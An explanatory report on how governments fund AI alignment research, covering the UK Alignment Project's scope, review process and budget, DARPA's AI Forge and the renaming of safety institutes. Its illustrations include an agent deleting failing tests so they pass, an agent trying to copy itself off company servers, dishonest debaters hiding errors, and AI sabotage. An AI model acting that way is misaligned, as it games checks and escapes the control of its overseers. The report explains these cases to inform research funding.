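# Alignment as a category in government research funding

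## What a research funding category is and how alignment became one

A research funding category is a subject heading under which a funder invites proposals, chooses among them and later adds up what it has spent. Cancer research and quantum computing are examples. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend without harmful side effects, is a newer one. Since 2025, governments have funded research under that name and much the same research under other names.

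The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 under the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now puts the fund at over £27 million, from a coalition of governments, companies and charities.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research, has run Safeguarded AI since 2024. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million, aims to provide mathematical guarantees for AI-written software and control systems, and has shifted towards cybersecurity since May 2026.

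AI Forge opened to universities in June 2026. It is a programme from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), a government testing office. DARPA gives no total budget on its programme page, but *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's online platform, lists a maximum of $1.5 million per project in the first round.

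### From policy goal to final report

Public research programmes go through much the same steps whatever their subject. AI Forge is a convenient example because its organisers have published most of the steps they took.

A programme starts from a policy goal. AI Forge's goal came from one sentence in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (making how AI systems work and make decisions understandable to people), AI control (here, building systems that reliably carry out human intent) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working as intended under deliberate attack).

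The funder then turns the goal into a funding call, a public invitation to propose research. The call's scope statement sets out which subjects may receive money. DARPA put its scope in a separate document, *AI Forge* (2026), which lists numbered challenges under each of the three subjects. The challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, so the future users of the research had a large role in choosing its problems.

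Eligibility rules determine who may apply for funding, separately from what they may study. AI Forge accepts US universities and military academies but excludes national laboratories, even as partners. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Each university may submit one abstract per round, on one challenge, and if it submits several, reviewers read only the first that meets the rules. Universities therefore do part of the selection themselves, since one with four suitable research groups must choose among them before officials review any abstract.

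A panel of reviewers then judges the proposals against published review criteria, such as the quality of the science or whether the team can do what it promises. In AI Forge, according to GovSignals, a contractor called Riverside Research collects abstracts of up to five pages and passes them to a Governing Council. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates the twelve-month awards, and at the end the teams demonstrate their results to the council. Funders commonly ask for written reports as well, and many publish a title and summary for each grant. Anyone counting the grants in a category usually has to work from those summaries.

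A word can drop out at any of these points. If a minister announces money for alignment but the criteria favor something else, the panel will fund that instead.

### Alignment and AI safety

Suppose a company tells an AI coding agent to get a program's failing tests to pass, and the agent deletes the tests. No tests fail any more, but the program is still broken. The agent is a small example of a misaligned system because it followed the literal instruction without doing what the company wanted.

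DARPA describes two ways such failures happen. In goal misspecification, the training objective does not capture what the developers want. An agent rewarded for passing tests by whatever means would be an example. In goal misgeneralisation, behaviour that worked in training fails badly in a new situation. An agent that learned to empty temporary folders on machines where they held only rubbish, for instance, might empty one that holds the only copy of someone's accounts. Neither is a bug in the ordinary sense, because no line of code is wrong.

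AI safety is a wider term than alignment. It covers harm from AI whatever the cause, including harm by people who misuse a system that works exactly as they want. Kyle (2025), writing to a parliamentary committee as the UK's technology secretary, separated the risk of "malicious actors misusing AI models" from risks that come from the models themselves. Alignment research mostly addresses the second kind. The boundary is not clean, though. A model that writes a fraudster's letters on request does what its user intends, but many researchers would still call it misaligned because the intentions of its developer and of everyone else count too. The distinction matters to funders because an agency could spend its whole safety budget on testing whether models help people build weapons and put nothing into alignment.

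### Three ways to draw a scope

Funders can define a category by goal, by list of problems or by method, and this choice greatly affects who qualifies. For example, a psychologist and a computer scientist might propose to measure how often programmers approve harmful code from an AI agent when the agent explains the code persuasively, and to design a review routine that catches more harmful code.

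A goal-based scope states what the research should achieve and lets applicants choose the subject and the tools. The Alignment Project's scope is broadly of this kind, since it calls for systems that follow human goals and stay under human oversight. The pair qualify easily, because better review by humans is better oversight. But so does almost anyone else who can argue for a connection. A team that already studies customer satisfaction with chatbots could say that it also helps AI do what people intend, and apply by changing only the wording. This is called relabelling, and under a goal-based scope only a panel that knows the field can guard against it.

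When a funder lists problems, as DARPA does in AI Forge, applicants have to find an entry that fits. The invented pair's study of human reviewers would come close to fitting one of the interpretability challenges, which concerns automated explanations that are fluent but unfaithful and lead people to trust a system too much. But DARPA wants a system that generates explanations and checks them continuously, so the study would fit only if the pair rebuilt it around such a system. Lists are easier to apply than goals, and they help researchers who want to know what the funder needs. But they exclude any problem that nobody thought of in time, so DARPA revises its list every six months.

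A funding category can be defined by the methods it supports. Safeguarded AI, for example, funds mathematical modelling and formal verification, which means computer-checked proof that a system meets a written specification. This excludes research on a programmer's gullibility, because nobody can specify gullibility formally and prove a theorem about it. A team that proves a power-grid controller can never exceed its limits could qualify, whether or not the proof has anything to do with what an AI system is trying to do. Reviewers can apply this kind of scope quickly and with little dispute, but the funder risks supporting good mathematics that contributes little to alignment.

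Few calls fit only one type. Every challenge on DARPA's list has a goal behind it, and ARIA limited its 2026 call both to a method and to security-critical systems.

### Why funders name a category

A government could fund alignment research from its general computer science budget without calling it alignment. DARPA nearly does this. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the letter that opened the programme to universities, programme manager Marge (2026) offered $750,000 to $3 million or more per project for work on interpretability, control and robustness, but did not list alignment as a subject. The people who reposted the letter on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, introduced it as a step towards getting "alignment research" into government and military use. They recognised it as alignment research without the label, so a funder that uses the label presumably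 wants it to do more than identify the work.

A funder may name a category partly to attract newcomers. Researchers in other fields are unlikely to search a general call for a problem they have never heard of, but they may well notice a fund with its own name. In the UK government's launch announcement, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", and Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a charitable backer, hoped the project would draw in people from other fields. The advisory board includes a psychologist and two theoretical computer scientists. Besides grants, the project offered up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon and a route to private investment. A named fund also gives other funders something to join. The backers now include OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department, none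 of which was listed at launch.

It is harder to show whether a name attracts people. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information from universities and takes them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". That seems too strong, because answering such a request takes a university little work compared with writing a full proposal, and few would ignore a chance of DARPA funding on any subject.

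A name also shows political commitment. The British announcement ties the fund to the government's Plan for Change, its programme for growth and public services, and presents alignment as a way to remove the distrust that hinders AI adoption. In the United States, the commitment can come from an executive order. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, an overview of what the agency used to call its AI research, cites an order of 29 September 2026 as the reason it is adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications. The agency now dates its support for super intelligence research to the early 1960s.

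The remaining reason is to make spending countable, and the same page shows the difficulty. NSF reports investments of over $700 million a year under the new heading, but the figure doesn't show how much of that money concerns superintelligence in any ordinary sense of the word. Still, a named fund makes some spending easier to track. The Alignment Project has visibly grown from £15 million to £27 million, whereas finding the alignment work inside a general computer science budget would mean reading the grants one by one.

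Topics can also move from one heading to another between rounds. AI Forge added a fourth subject, AI assurance, for its second round. GovSignals lists two problems under it: checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, and justifying continued trust in a system on a mission. Both closely resemble challenges that were listed under interpretability and control in the first round. The number of interpretability awards could therefore fall from the first round to the second even if no researcher changed subject.

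### The institutes that dropped "safety"

While alignment was becoming a category for British grants, the British and American institutes closest to the subject were renamed without the word "safety".

The UK went first, when Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Yet Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If both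 were right, the new name mostly described the staff's existing work and made clear to the public what they would not work on.

That list of risks hardly covers alignment, since every example is of people using AI to do harm. Kyle left room for alignment at the end of the letter he sent to the committee ten days later, where he wrote that the government must not ignore risks from the models themselves. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months after that, so alignment research kept its place there even though the institute's name no longer included "safety".

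The American change came on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reasons were more commercial. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would focus more on the potential of commercial AI systems while continuing to evaluate their safety and vulnerabilities. The office's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

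In late May 2026, the AI Safety Consortium, which NIST had set up under the Biden administration, also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reported that the change was meant "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals" of innovation and adoption. Canada and Australia each still have an AI Safety Institute, and both institutes back the Alignment Project.

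US CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably under the same executive order that NSF cites. NIST's page of that name repeats the 2025 sentence about industry's point of contact almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

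## How the UK Alignment Project defines eligible work

In the summer of 2025, applicants had to work out the Alignment Project's scope from AISI's application guidance, a web page of research priorities, a further page on each of eleven research areas and, by mid-August, two editions of answers to applicants' questions. Some of these documents allow a wider range of work than others. All are from the only funding round AISI has run so far. AISI planned another for summer 2026 but later told applicants on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, to expect no similar programme that year.

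### What AISI means by alignment

The UK government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, defines alignment as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". It says the systems should also perform reliably in high-stakes environments and remain under human oversight and control. AISI's February 2026 announcement of the first awards, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under oversight and control.

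Both definitions start from the usual meaning of alignment and add oversight, which is a different property. However closely people watch a system, it could be trying to do what they intend or something else. By including oversight, AISI made research on supervising AI systems eligible, whatever those systems are trying to do. The phrase about high-stakes reliability broadens eligibility further. For example, a program that reads X-rays and fails on images from a new make of scanner is unreliable in a high-stakes setting, though it has no aim that conflicts with the doctor's.

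In its launch announcement, the UK government described alignment more loosely, as making sure that the technology "always acts in our interests". By February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it was instead describing systems that "reliably act as we intend them to". Interests and intentions can differ, since an assistant that refuses to order a smoker's cigarettes may serve the smoker's interests while ignoring what the smoker asked for. The difference in wording probably had little effect on grants, because applicants worked from AISI's documents.

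### The control question and the alignment question

AISI's *Our priority research areas* restates the definition as two questions, and a project is in scope if it addresses either. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place. In the version it posted on LessWrong, *The Alignment Project*, AISI labelled these questions "AI Control" and "AI Alignment" respectively.

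Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers, and the agent tries to copy itself to a machine outside the company. An engineer working on the control question might cut off the agent's outside network access, or have another model inspect its commands and block suspicious ones. If this works, the copy never leaves, but the agent is as misaligned as before. A researcher working on the alignment question would try to train an agent that never makes the attempt. Only the alignment question, then, concerns alignment in the narrow sense. The control question widens the label to include work that could succeed completely without making any system better aligned. (AI Forge uses "AI control" for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is closer to AISI's alignment question.)

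AISI separates control and alignment in its own organisation. *Our Research Agenda*, which covers the whole institute, has a section on each. It justifies control research on the grounds that current alignment methods cannot guarantee that an AI's goals match human intentions. It justifies alignment research on the grounds that methods of overseeing or controlling very capable systems will probably become unreliable, so researchers need to find ways to stop systems from attempting harm at all. A funder that accepts both arguments has good reason to fund both kinds of research, though AISI could have given the project a name that covered both. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, in the newsletter Transformer, listed alignment as one of three subjects the fund would support, alongside control and interpretability.

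The questions also narrow the label, because both concern actions that pose risks to collective security. The coding agent that deletes failing tests is misaligned under any of the definitions above, but a broken program at one company doesn't threaten collective security. A team studying that agent would need to argue that the same behavior could do far more damage in a more capable system. Most alignment researchers could easily make that argument. A team that wants chatbots to match each user's taste in prose would have much more trouble linking its work to collective security, even though that work fits the phrase "operate according to our goals" well.

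### Eleven research areas

AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven research areas under the two questions. AISI organised them mostly by discipline, so that specialists could go straight to their own subject, and ordered them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

| Research area | What AISI wants from it |
| --- | --- |
| Information theory and cryptography | Proofs about what AI systems can hide or reveal about their behaviour |
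| Computational complexity theory | Guarantees and impossibility results for supervising stronger systems |
| Economic theory and game theory | Incentives that lead strategic AI agents to behave well |
| Probabilistic methods | Estimates of dangerous behaviour too rare to observe directly |
| Learning theory | Explanations of how training shapes behaviour in new situations |
| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | Tests and proofs that agents cannot game their rewards |
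| Cognitive science | Ways around the biases and limits of human supervisors |
| Interpretability | Understanding of how AI systems work and make decisions |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | Measurable tasks that capture alignment problems |
| Methods for post-training and elicitation | Ways to refine, probe and constrain a trained model |
| AI control | Safety measures that still work when alignment has failed |

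In *Our priority research areas*, AISI also invites projects that address either question through a problem it has not listed, and suggests looking for ideas in the lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. Every applicant was nevertheless asked on the application form to choose their proposal's main area. An applicant with an unlisted topic presumably picked the nearest listed area, so the area on a form is only a rough guide to the work.

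Each area page sets out open problems, often in enough detail for a specialist to start work. The examples that follow come from complexity theory, economics and cognitive science.

### Complexity theory and debate

Complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources a computation needs. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* applies it mainly to scalable oversight, the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system for work that people cannot efficiently judge. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge rewards the one that gave the more truthful and useful information. For example, if one system claims that a million-line program has no security holes, the judge cannot read the whole program, but the opponent only has to point to one hole, and the judge can check those few lines.

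Debate has a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps and hide the error where the honest debater cannot find it. AISI's alignment team explains in its research agenda that the dishonest side can build such an argument in polynomial time, while the honest side might need exponential time to refute it. For a problem of size 100, a polynomial method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while an exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A judge who sees the honest debater fail to find the error may conclude that the argument has none.

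In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a newer version, called prover-estimator debate, to avoid this. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can check. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the hidden error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that when both sides play as well as they can, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. The proof needs several assumptions, including stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not overturn the final answer.

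AISI's open problem concerns the estimator. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. If no faster algorithm works, nobody could build the player the theorem describes for a problem of realistic size. AISI suspects that exponential time is necessary, and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would be enough.

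A complexity theorist could work on this for a year without running an AI model. The work counts as alignment research because the theorem supports one step in a longer argument that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) divides that argument into four claims: the system has become good at the debate game, being good at the game implies being mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest once people are using it, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The theorem supports only the second claim. Even a perfect proof would leave the other three open, which is one reason AISI needed other disciplines as well.

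### Economic theory and contracts

Economists have long studied how one person, the principal, can delegate work to another, the agent, whose actions the principal cannot fully observe or predict. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* proposes treating people as the principal and an AI system as the agent, and one of its problems starts from a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll. Carroll showed that when a principal does not know everything the agent could do and wants the highest guaranteed payoff, the optimal contract is linear, meaning the agent gets a fixed share of the output.

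Suppose the agent receives a share α of the output, and the principal knows of one task that produces output y₀ at a cost of c₀ to the agent. The agent can always earn αy₀ − c₀ by doing that task. It will switch to an unknown alternative with output y only if it earns at least as much, so αy must be at least αy₀ − c₀, even if the alternative costs the agent nothing. Output therefore cannot fall below y₀ − c₀/α, whatever else the agent knows how to do. If the share is a half, the known output is 100 and the known cost is 10, output is at least 80 and the principal keeps at least 40.

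However, Carroll's result assumes that the agent has no action, such as corporate sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. Suppose the unknown alternative doubles output to 200 but also wrecks the principal's factory, a loss that the output figure leaves out. The agent collects 100, so it has an incentive to choose that alternative. Assuming away sabotage is tolerable for an ordinary employee, who might go to prison for it, but AISI does not want to do so when the agent is an AI. It asks for the optimal mechanism when the principal must accept a less useful system to lower the probability of harm. For example, cutting an AI agent off from the internet makes it both less dangerous and less useful.

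How much economics can offer here is open to debate. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), a position paper, argues that some recent terms for scheming by AI systems, such as "covert subversion", describe behaviour that was already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules and incentives, and that the field has ways to mitigate it. If that is right, AISI was wise to recruit economists. The Carroll problem suggests a more modest hope, because a standard result fails where it matters most for dangerous AI and needs repair before anyone can use it.

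### Cognitive science and human judges

AI companies train models partly by asking people to rate outputs or say which they prefer, then adjusting the model accordingly. AISI's *Cognitive Science* considers what happens when the model knows more about the task than its raters. Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over many judgements, but systematic mistakes do not. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, hiring more raters will only teach the model more reliably to sound confident.

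One of AISI's open problems is whether companies could improve alignment by giving more weight to judgements that raters feel sure about. Giving more weight to more accurate judgements can reduce error. For example, if two people estimate the quality of an answer, their errors might be independent, with a variance of 1 for the careful rater and 4 for the careless one. A plain average has an error variance of 1.25, while giving the careful rater four-fifths of the weight reduces it to 0.8. AISI suggests discounting either individual choices that a rater was unsure of or raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

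The calculation only works if more confident raters are more accurate, which is doubtful when they are judging a persuasive model. The raters it has fooled most thoroughly may also be the most confident, and giving their judgments more weight would then make the training signal worse. Algebra can't settle this without experiments on people, which psychologists know how to run but most AI researchers do not.

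The same page covers human auditors who review suspicious actions by AI agents. AISI expects them to struggle with unfamiliar code and to get bored, since nearly everything they see will be harmless. The psychologist and computer scientist imagined earlier, who wanted to measure how often programmers approve harmful code from an AI agent, could submit their proposal here almost unchanged.

### Control outside the control area

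The study of auditors answers the control question, although it belongs to cognitive science. The economics page also includes the problem of how to safely use a model that its developers know is misaligned. The AI control area covers practical techniques, such as restricting what AI systems can do and using other models to oversee them. Counting only that area's projects would underestimate how much control research the fund invited.

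There is also a technical reason to fund control alongside alignment in the narrow sense. The mathematical guarantees that AISI hopes for would usually cover a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is one in a million and a system takes ten million actions, about ten fall outside the guarantee. Standard learning theory treats those ten as random. AISI's alignment team points out that the worst case is a system capable enough to choose them, and ten failures chosen by the system could be far more damaging than ten random ones. One open problem in AISI's *Learning Theory*, which covers how models learn, is therefore whether researchers can restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε cases, a question close to that of control.

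### Rulings on borderline subjects

Applicants soon asked about subjects near the edge of the scope, and AISI published its answers in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The second edition, dated 13 August, added questions from an online briefing on 11 August.

When an applicant asked whether international relations, governance and policy studies would count, AISI said it welcomed non-technical work that fitted the project's priorities and passed the selection criteria. It accepted work on data privacy and the security of AI software and hardware "if linked to AI safety and security risks". Research that investigated new threats without offering a defence was eligible if it was relevant to AI safety and potentially useful. AISI did not define AI when asked, but it said projects on vision models were eligible if they could show relevance and potential impact for AI safety.

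In most of these answers AISI asked for a connection to AI safety. In none of them did it ask whether the project would make AI systems do what people intend. The working test therefore looks like relevance to AI safety, which is a wider category than alignment. AISI came closest to stating such a test when an applicant remarked that the two priority questions were much broader than the listed areas, and asked whether grants would go only to those areas. It replied that the fund "seeks alignment with stated research priorities" but would also consider new ideas that bear on AI safety. ("Alignment" in that reply only means agreement.)

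AISI's chief scientist interpreted the scope similarly broadly in the same month. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a discussion thread for users of the proof-checking language Lean, Irving (2025) invited specialists in formal verification to take part. Irving thought they could either formalise mathematical results about safety or do conventional software verification to harden the infrastructure and tools on which safety depends. The second kind of work, such as proving that a server has no exploitable bugs, is valuable but involves no claim about what any AI system is trying to do.

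*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* points to a narrower test, limiting eligible scope to research that contributes to "AI alignment and control". For relevance, AISI requires every proposal to fit the project's objectives and says it is focused on risks from misaligned systems. It only "particularly" welcomes proposals that fit the listed research priorities. As written, the guidance therefore requires a project to address misalignment, but not to fall within any of the eleven areas.

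A hospital might host two privacy projects. One team studies an AI agent that sends patient records to an outside service because that is the quickest way to finish its task. The other encrypts the records so that thieves cannot read them. Both teams could describe a link to AI security if the records also train a diagnostic model, but only the first is working on misalignment or ways to contain it. A reviewer who used only the clarification answers might admit both projects, while one who followed the guidance should reject the encryption project.

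The guidance is probably the better statement of the rule. AISI told applicants to read it before the clarifications, which are brief answers to general questions, some of them first given at the briefing. Its staff may well have written "AI safety" as shorthand for the project's objectives. Relevance to AI safety fairly describes what made a proposal worth submitting, but the formal requirement was a link to misaligned systems or their control. The wording is still inconsistent, because the answer on non-technical work, taken literally, requires a governance scholar's proposal to fit the priorities, while the guidance makes that fit only desirable for everyone. AISI advised anyone unsure to apply and let it decide, so in practice the boundary depended on the reviewers.

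### Why AISI wanted a broad scope

AISI hoped to bring new people into the field. In the guidance, it welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" the subject and said the problem would need researchers who might never have considered it. Irving told the Lean users that a core theme of the project was getting more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theoretical subjects to work on safety.

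The agenda's breadth reflects a plan that AISI's alignment team published in May 2025, before the fund opened. The team would take a promising approach such as debate, sketch the full argument that it makes a system safe, and look for gaps. It expected that many gaps could become well-defined problems in existing fields, which experts there could solve without first learning everything about alignment. The team thought existing problems alone could support a tenfold increase in the number of theorists working on alignment. The plan divides one large problem among specialists, which is why a government call about dangerous AI includes a question about an estimator's running time.

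AISI also chose areas that it considered neglected. On LessWrong, The Alignment Project described the agenda as deliberately focused on areas that the safety community "currently underrates". This description needs some caution, since AISI also acknowledged that some areas had more detail than others mainly because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Debate and scalable oversight take up much of the agenda, and Irving is one of the inventors of debate. AISI told applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance, but outsiders looking for a problem will naturally turn to the pages that list the most problems.

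One commenter on the alignment team's plan did not expect debate to work out, but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. Someone replied that it was indeed important for some of the results not to depend on debate. That is a reasonable defence of studying human error, or whether several pieces of evidence are independent, because these questions arise under almost any method of supervision. It is a weaker defence of studying the estimator's running time, which matters little if nobody uses prover-estimator debate.

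Other terms of the call affected who could take advantage of its broad scope. AISI set no nationality restriction and no limit on the number of distinct proposals from one institution, so a university did not have to choose among its research groups, as it must in AI Forge. But when a career changer with little research experience asked about applying, AISI replied that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. The newcomers it had in mind were mostly established experts in other subjects. AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly and six to 24 months for the project's grants in general, with monthly payment in arrears against milestones. A psychologist can plan a rating experiment on that schedule, but a theorist cannot as easily promise to prove by a given month that an exponential-time algorithm is unavoidable, so theorists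 had reason to propose the safer problems on the list.

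## How alignment proposals were judged and what was funded

AISI left borderline cases to its reviewers, so in practice they decided what counted as alignment research. They funded 60 projects out of more than 800 applications.

### From expression of interest to award

Applicants began with an expression of interest, a form that allowed 500 words on the research problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. In its guidance, AISI set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and planned to give results on 17 September. If AISI kept to that timetable, its reviewers assessed about 160 forms per working day.

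After checking eligibility, AISI passed the forms to its research sponsors, experts who would later help the shortlisted teams. The sponsors applied five criteria. A proposal had to be relevant to the project's objectives, feasible within its budget and timeline, and innovative rather than incremental. It had to be actionable, with tangible outputs and a route to the people who would use them. The team also needed the expertise and resources to deliver it.

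AISI told applicants that they must pass all five criteria, but when one applicant asked which criteria tended to decide the shortlist, it replied that it evaluated the forms "holistically". Requiring a pass on all five would rule out a theorist who has an excellent plan for proving that some kind of oversight is impossible but no idea who would use the proof, because the plan fails on actionability. A reviewer who forms an overall view could let it through. Even a proposal with an 80% chance of passing each criterion would have only a 33% chance of passing all five, if the criteria were independent.

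AISI shortlisted 101 proposals. Each team then had three or four weeks to work with its sponsor on methods, risks, budget and what AISI calls the theory of change, or how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers assessed the full applications, and a board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win.

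AISI gives the total number of applications only as "800+", so at most 12.6% reached the shortlist. Of the shortlisted applications, 59% won funding, for an overall success rate of at most 7.5%. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections (about 94%) came at the first stage. Some of those applicants may have failed the eligibility checks, but the independent panel saw none of their proposals, so the sponsors made the decision for most applicants.

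A good argument for this arrangement is that a general panel reading at that speed might have missed relabelling that specialists would notice. But the first reviewers were close to the institute that wrote the agenda, and may have favoured approaches they already believed in. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they did, because AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

### How reliably experts can rank safety proposals

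The closest evidence on whether experts would pick the same proposals twice comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). It tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, and first had to find out how far human researchers agree.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. They then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the other pair's preferences. Random choice would match 50% of the time.

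| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, agreement was barely better than chance, and discussion did not improve it overall. Agreement was clear only for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons.

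As a rough guide, if two reviewers' scores follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, they prefer the same proposal with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Agreement of 53% implies a correlation of about 0.09, which makes one reviewer's score almost useless for predicting the other's. Agreement of 68% implies a correlation of about 0.54.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%. These were fairly clear choices, usually clearer than the one a panel faces when deciding which proposal gets the last available grant.

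The discussions also showed why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In another 17% one of them had misread the proposal. AISI's process addresses some of these causes by letting a sponsor clarify confusing text before the panel reads it and by using pass-or-fail criteria, so reviewers don't have to weigh novelty against feasibility. But if more proposals pass than the fund can afford, someone still has to weigh the two.

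The study probably understates how well the Alignment Project's reviewers could judge proposals. Researchers in the study had 150 minutes for fifteen proposals, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that ten minutes each was enough to form a considered opinion. AISI's final reviewers had full applications and presumably more time. Real applicants also vary more than proposals from one model, so some of the 800 must have been easy to reject. The results are more worrying for proposals near the cut-off, especially at the first stage, where reviewers had short forms and little time.

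AI models could not have settled the close cases either. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the human labels 60% of the time, and chance could explain the other models' scores. Models often changed their estimates when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points.

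### Whether £27 million was available or awarded

The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million in February 2026, when six new partners joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total.

AISI and its partners most likely committed the fund's whole £27 million to the first round. In February, AISI and the UK government both described the money as "available" for alignment research and promised a second round that summer, so a reader could reasonably have expected some to be left for it. But by August, the fund's home page stated that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, published when the company joined, also describes the money as paying for more projects "in the current round". AISI and its partners would not have paid out the whole sum by August, since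 grants are paid monthly in arrears.

On that reading the average award is about £450,000. At that average, OpenAI's contribution would cover about twelve projects.

It is less clear whether the total includes computing credits. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* listed £5 million in Amazon cloud credits at launch but did not specify whether they were part of the £15 million. AISI told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals" and described a "substantial compute budget" in a separate answer, which suggests that the credits were additional. If they were included, the first round had about £22 million for everything else, or £367,000 per project. The calculation is also uncertain because AISI said companies might receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

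Even the lower figure is large for this field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy is the largest philanthropic funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £27 million is about $36 million, three times as much. This somewhat overstates the Alignment Project's relative size, since its grants can run for up to two years and the Open Philanthropy figure covers one. Charities and companies also supplied part of the £27 million, so the comparison is not between government and charitable spending.

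### Companies among the funders

The coalition includes government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, research funders such as UK Research and Innovation, charitable backers such as Schmidt Sciences, and venture capital. It also includes four companies that build AI systems or sell the computing power to run them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

Companies could steer research on their own products' failures, because AISI's rules let each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. A company might mark down a study likely to show that its main safety method doesn't work, or favour work that its engineers could use straight away.

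OpenAI answered that its grant did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support. This is believable because OpenAI announced its contribution on the day AISI announced the awards. OpenAI also said it wanted independent work because, if today's dominant methods stop working on more capable systems, the field will need ideas that did not come from the companies using those methods.

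The reply works only if OpenAI also had no say in which approved projects its money funded. Suppose reviewers approve 70 projects and the fund can afford 48. A company that pays for 12 more, and picks them itself, could avoid funding any study critical of its methods without changing any scores. OpenAI's promise not to influence the process appears to rule this out, but it covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon joined at launch, before the review began, so the rule on separate scoring could have mattered more for them.

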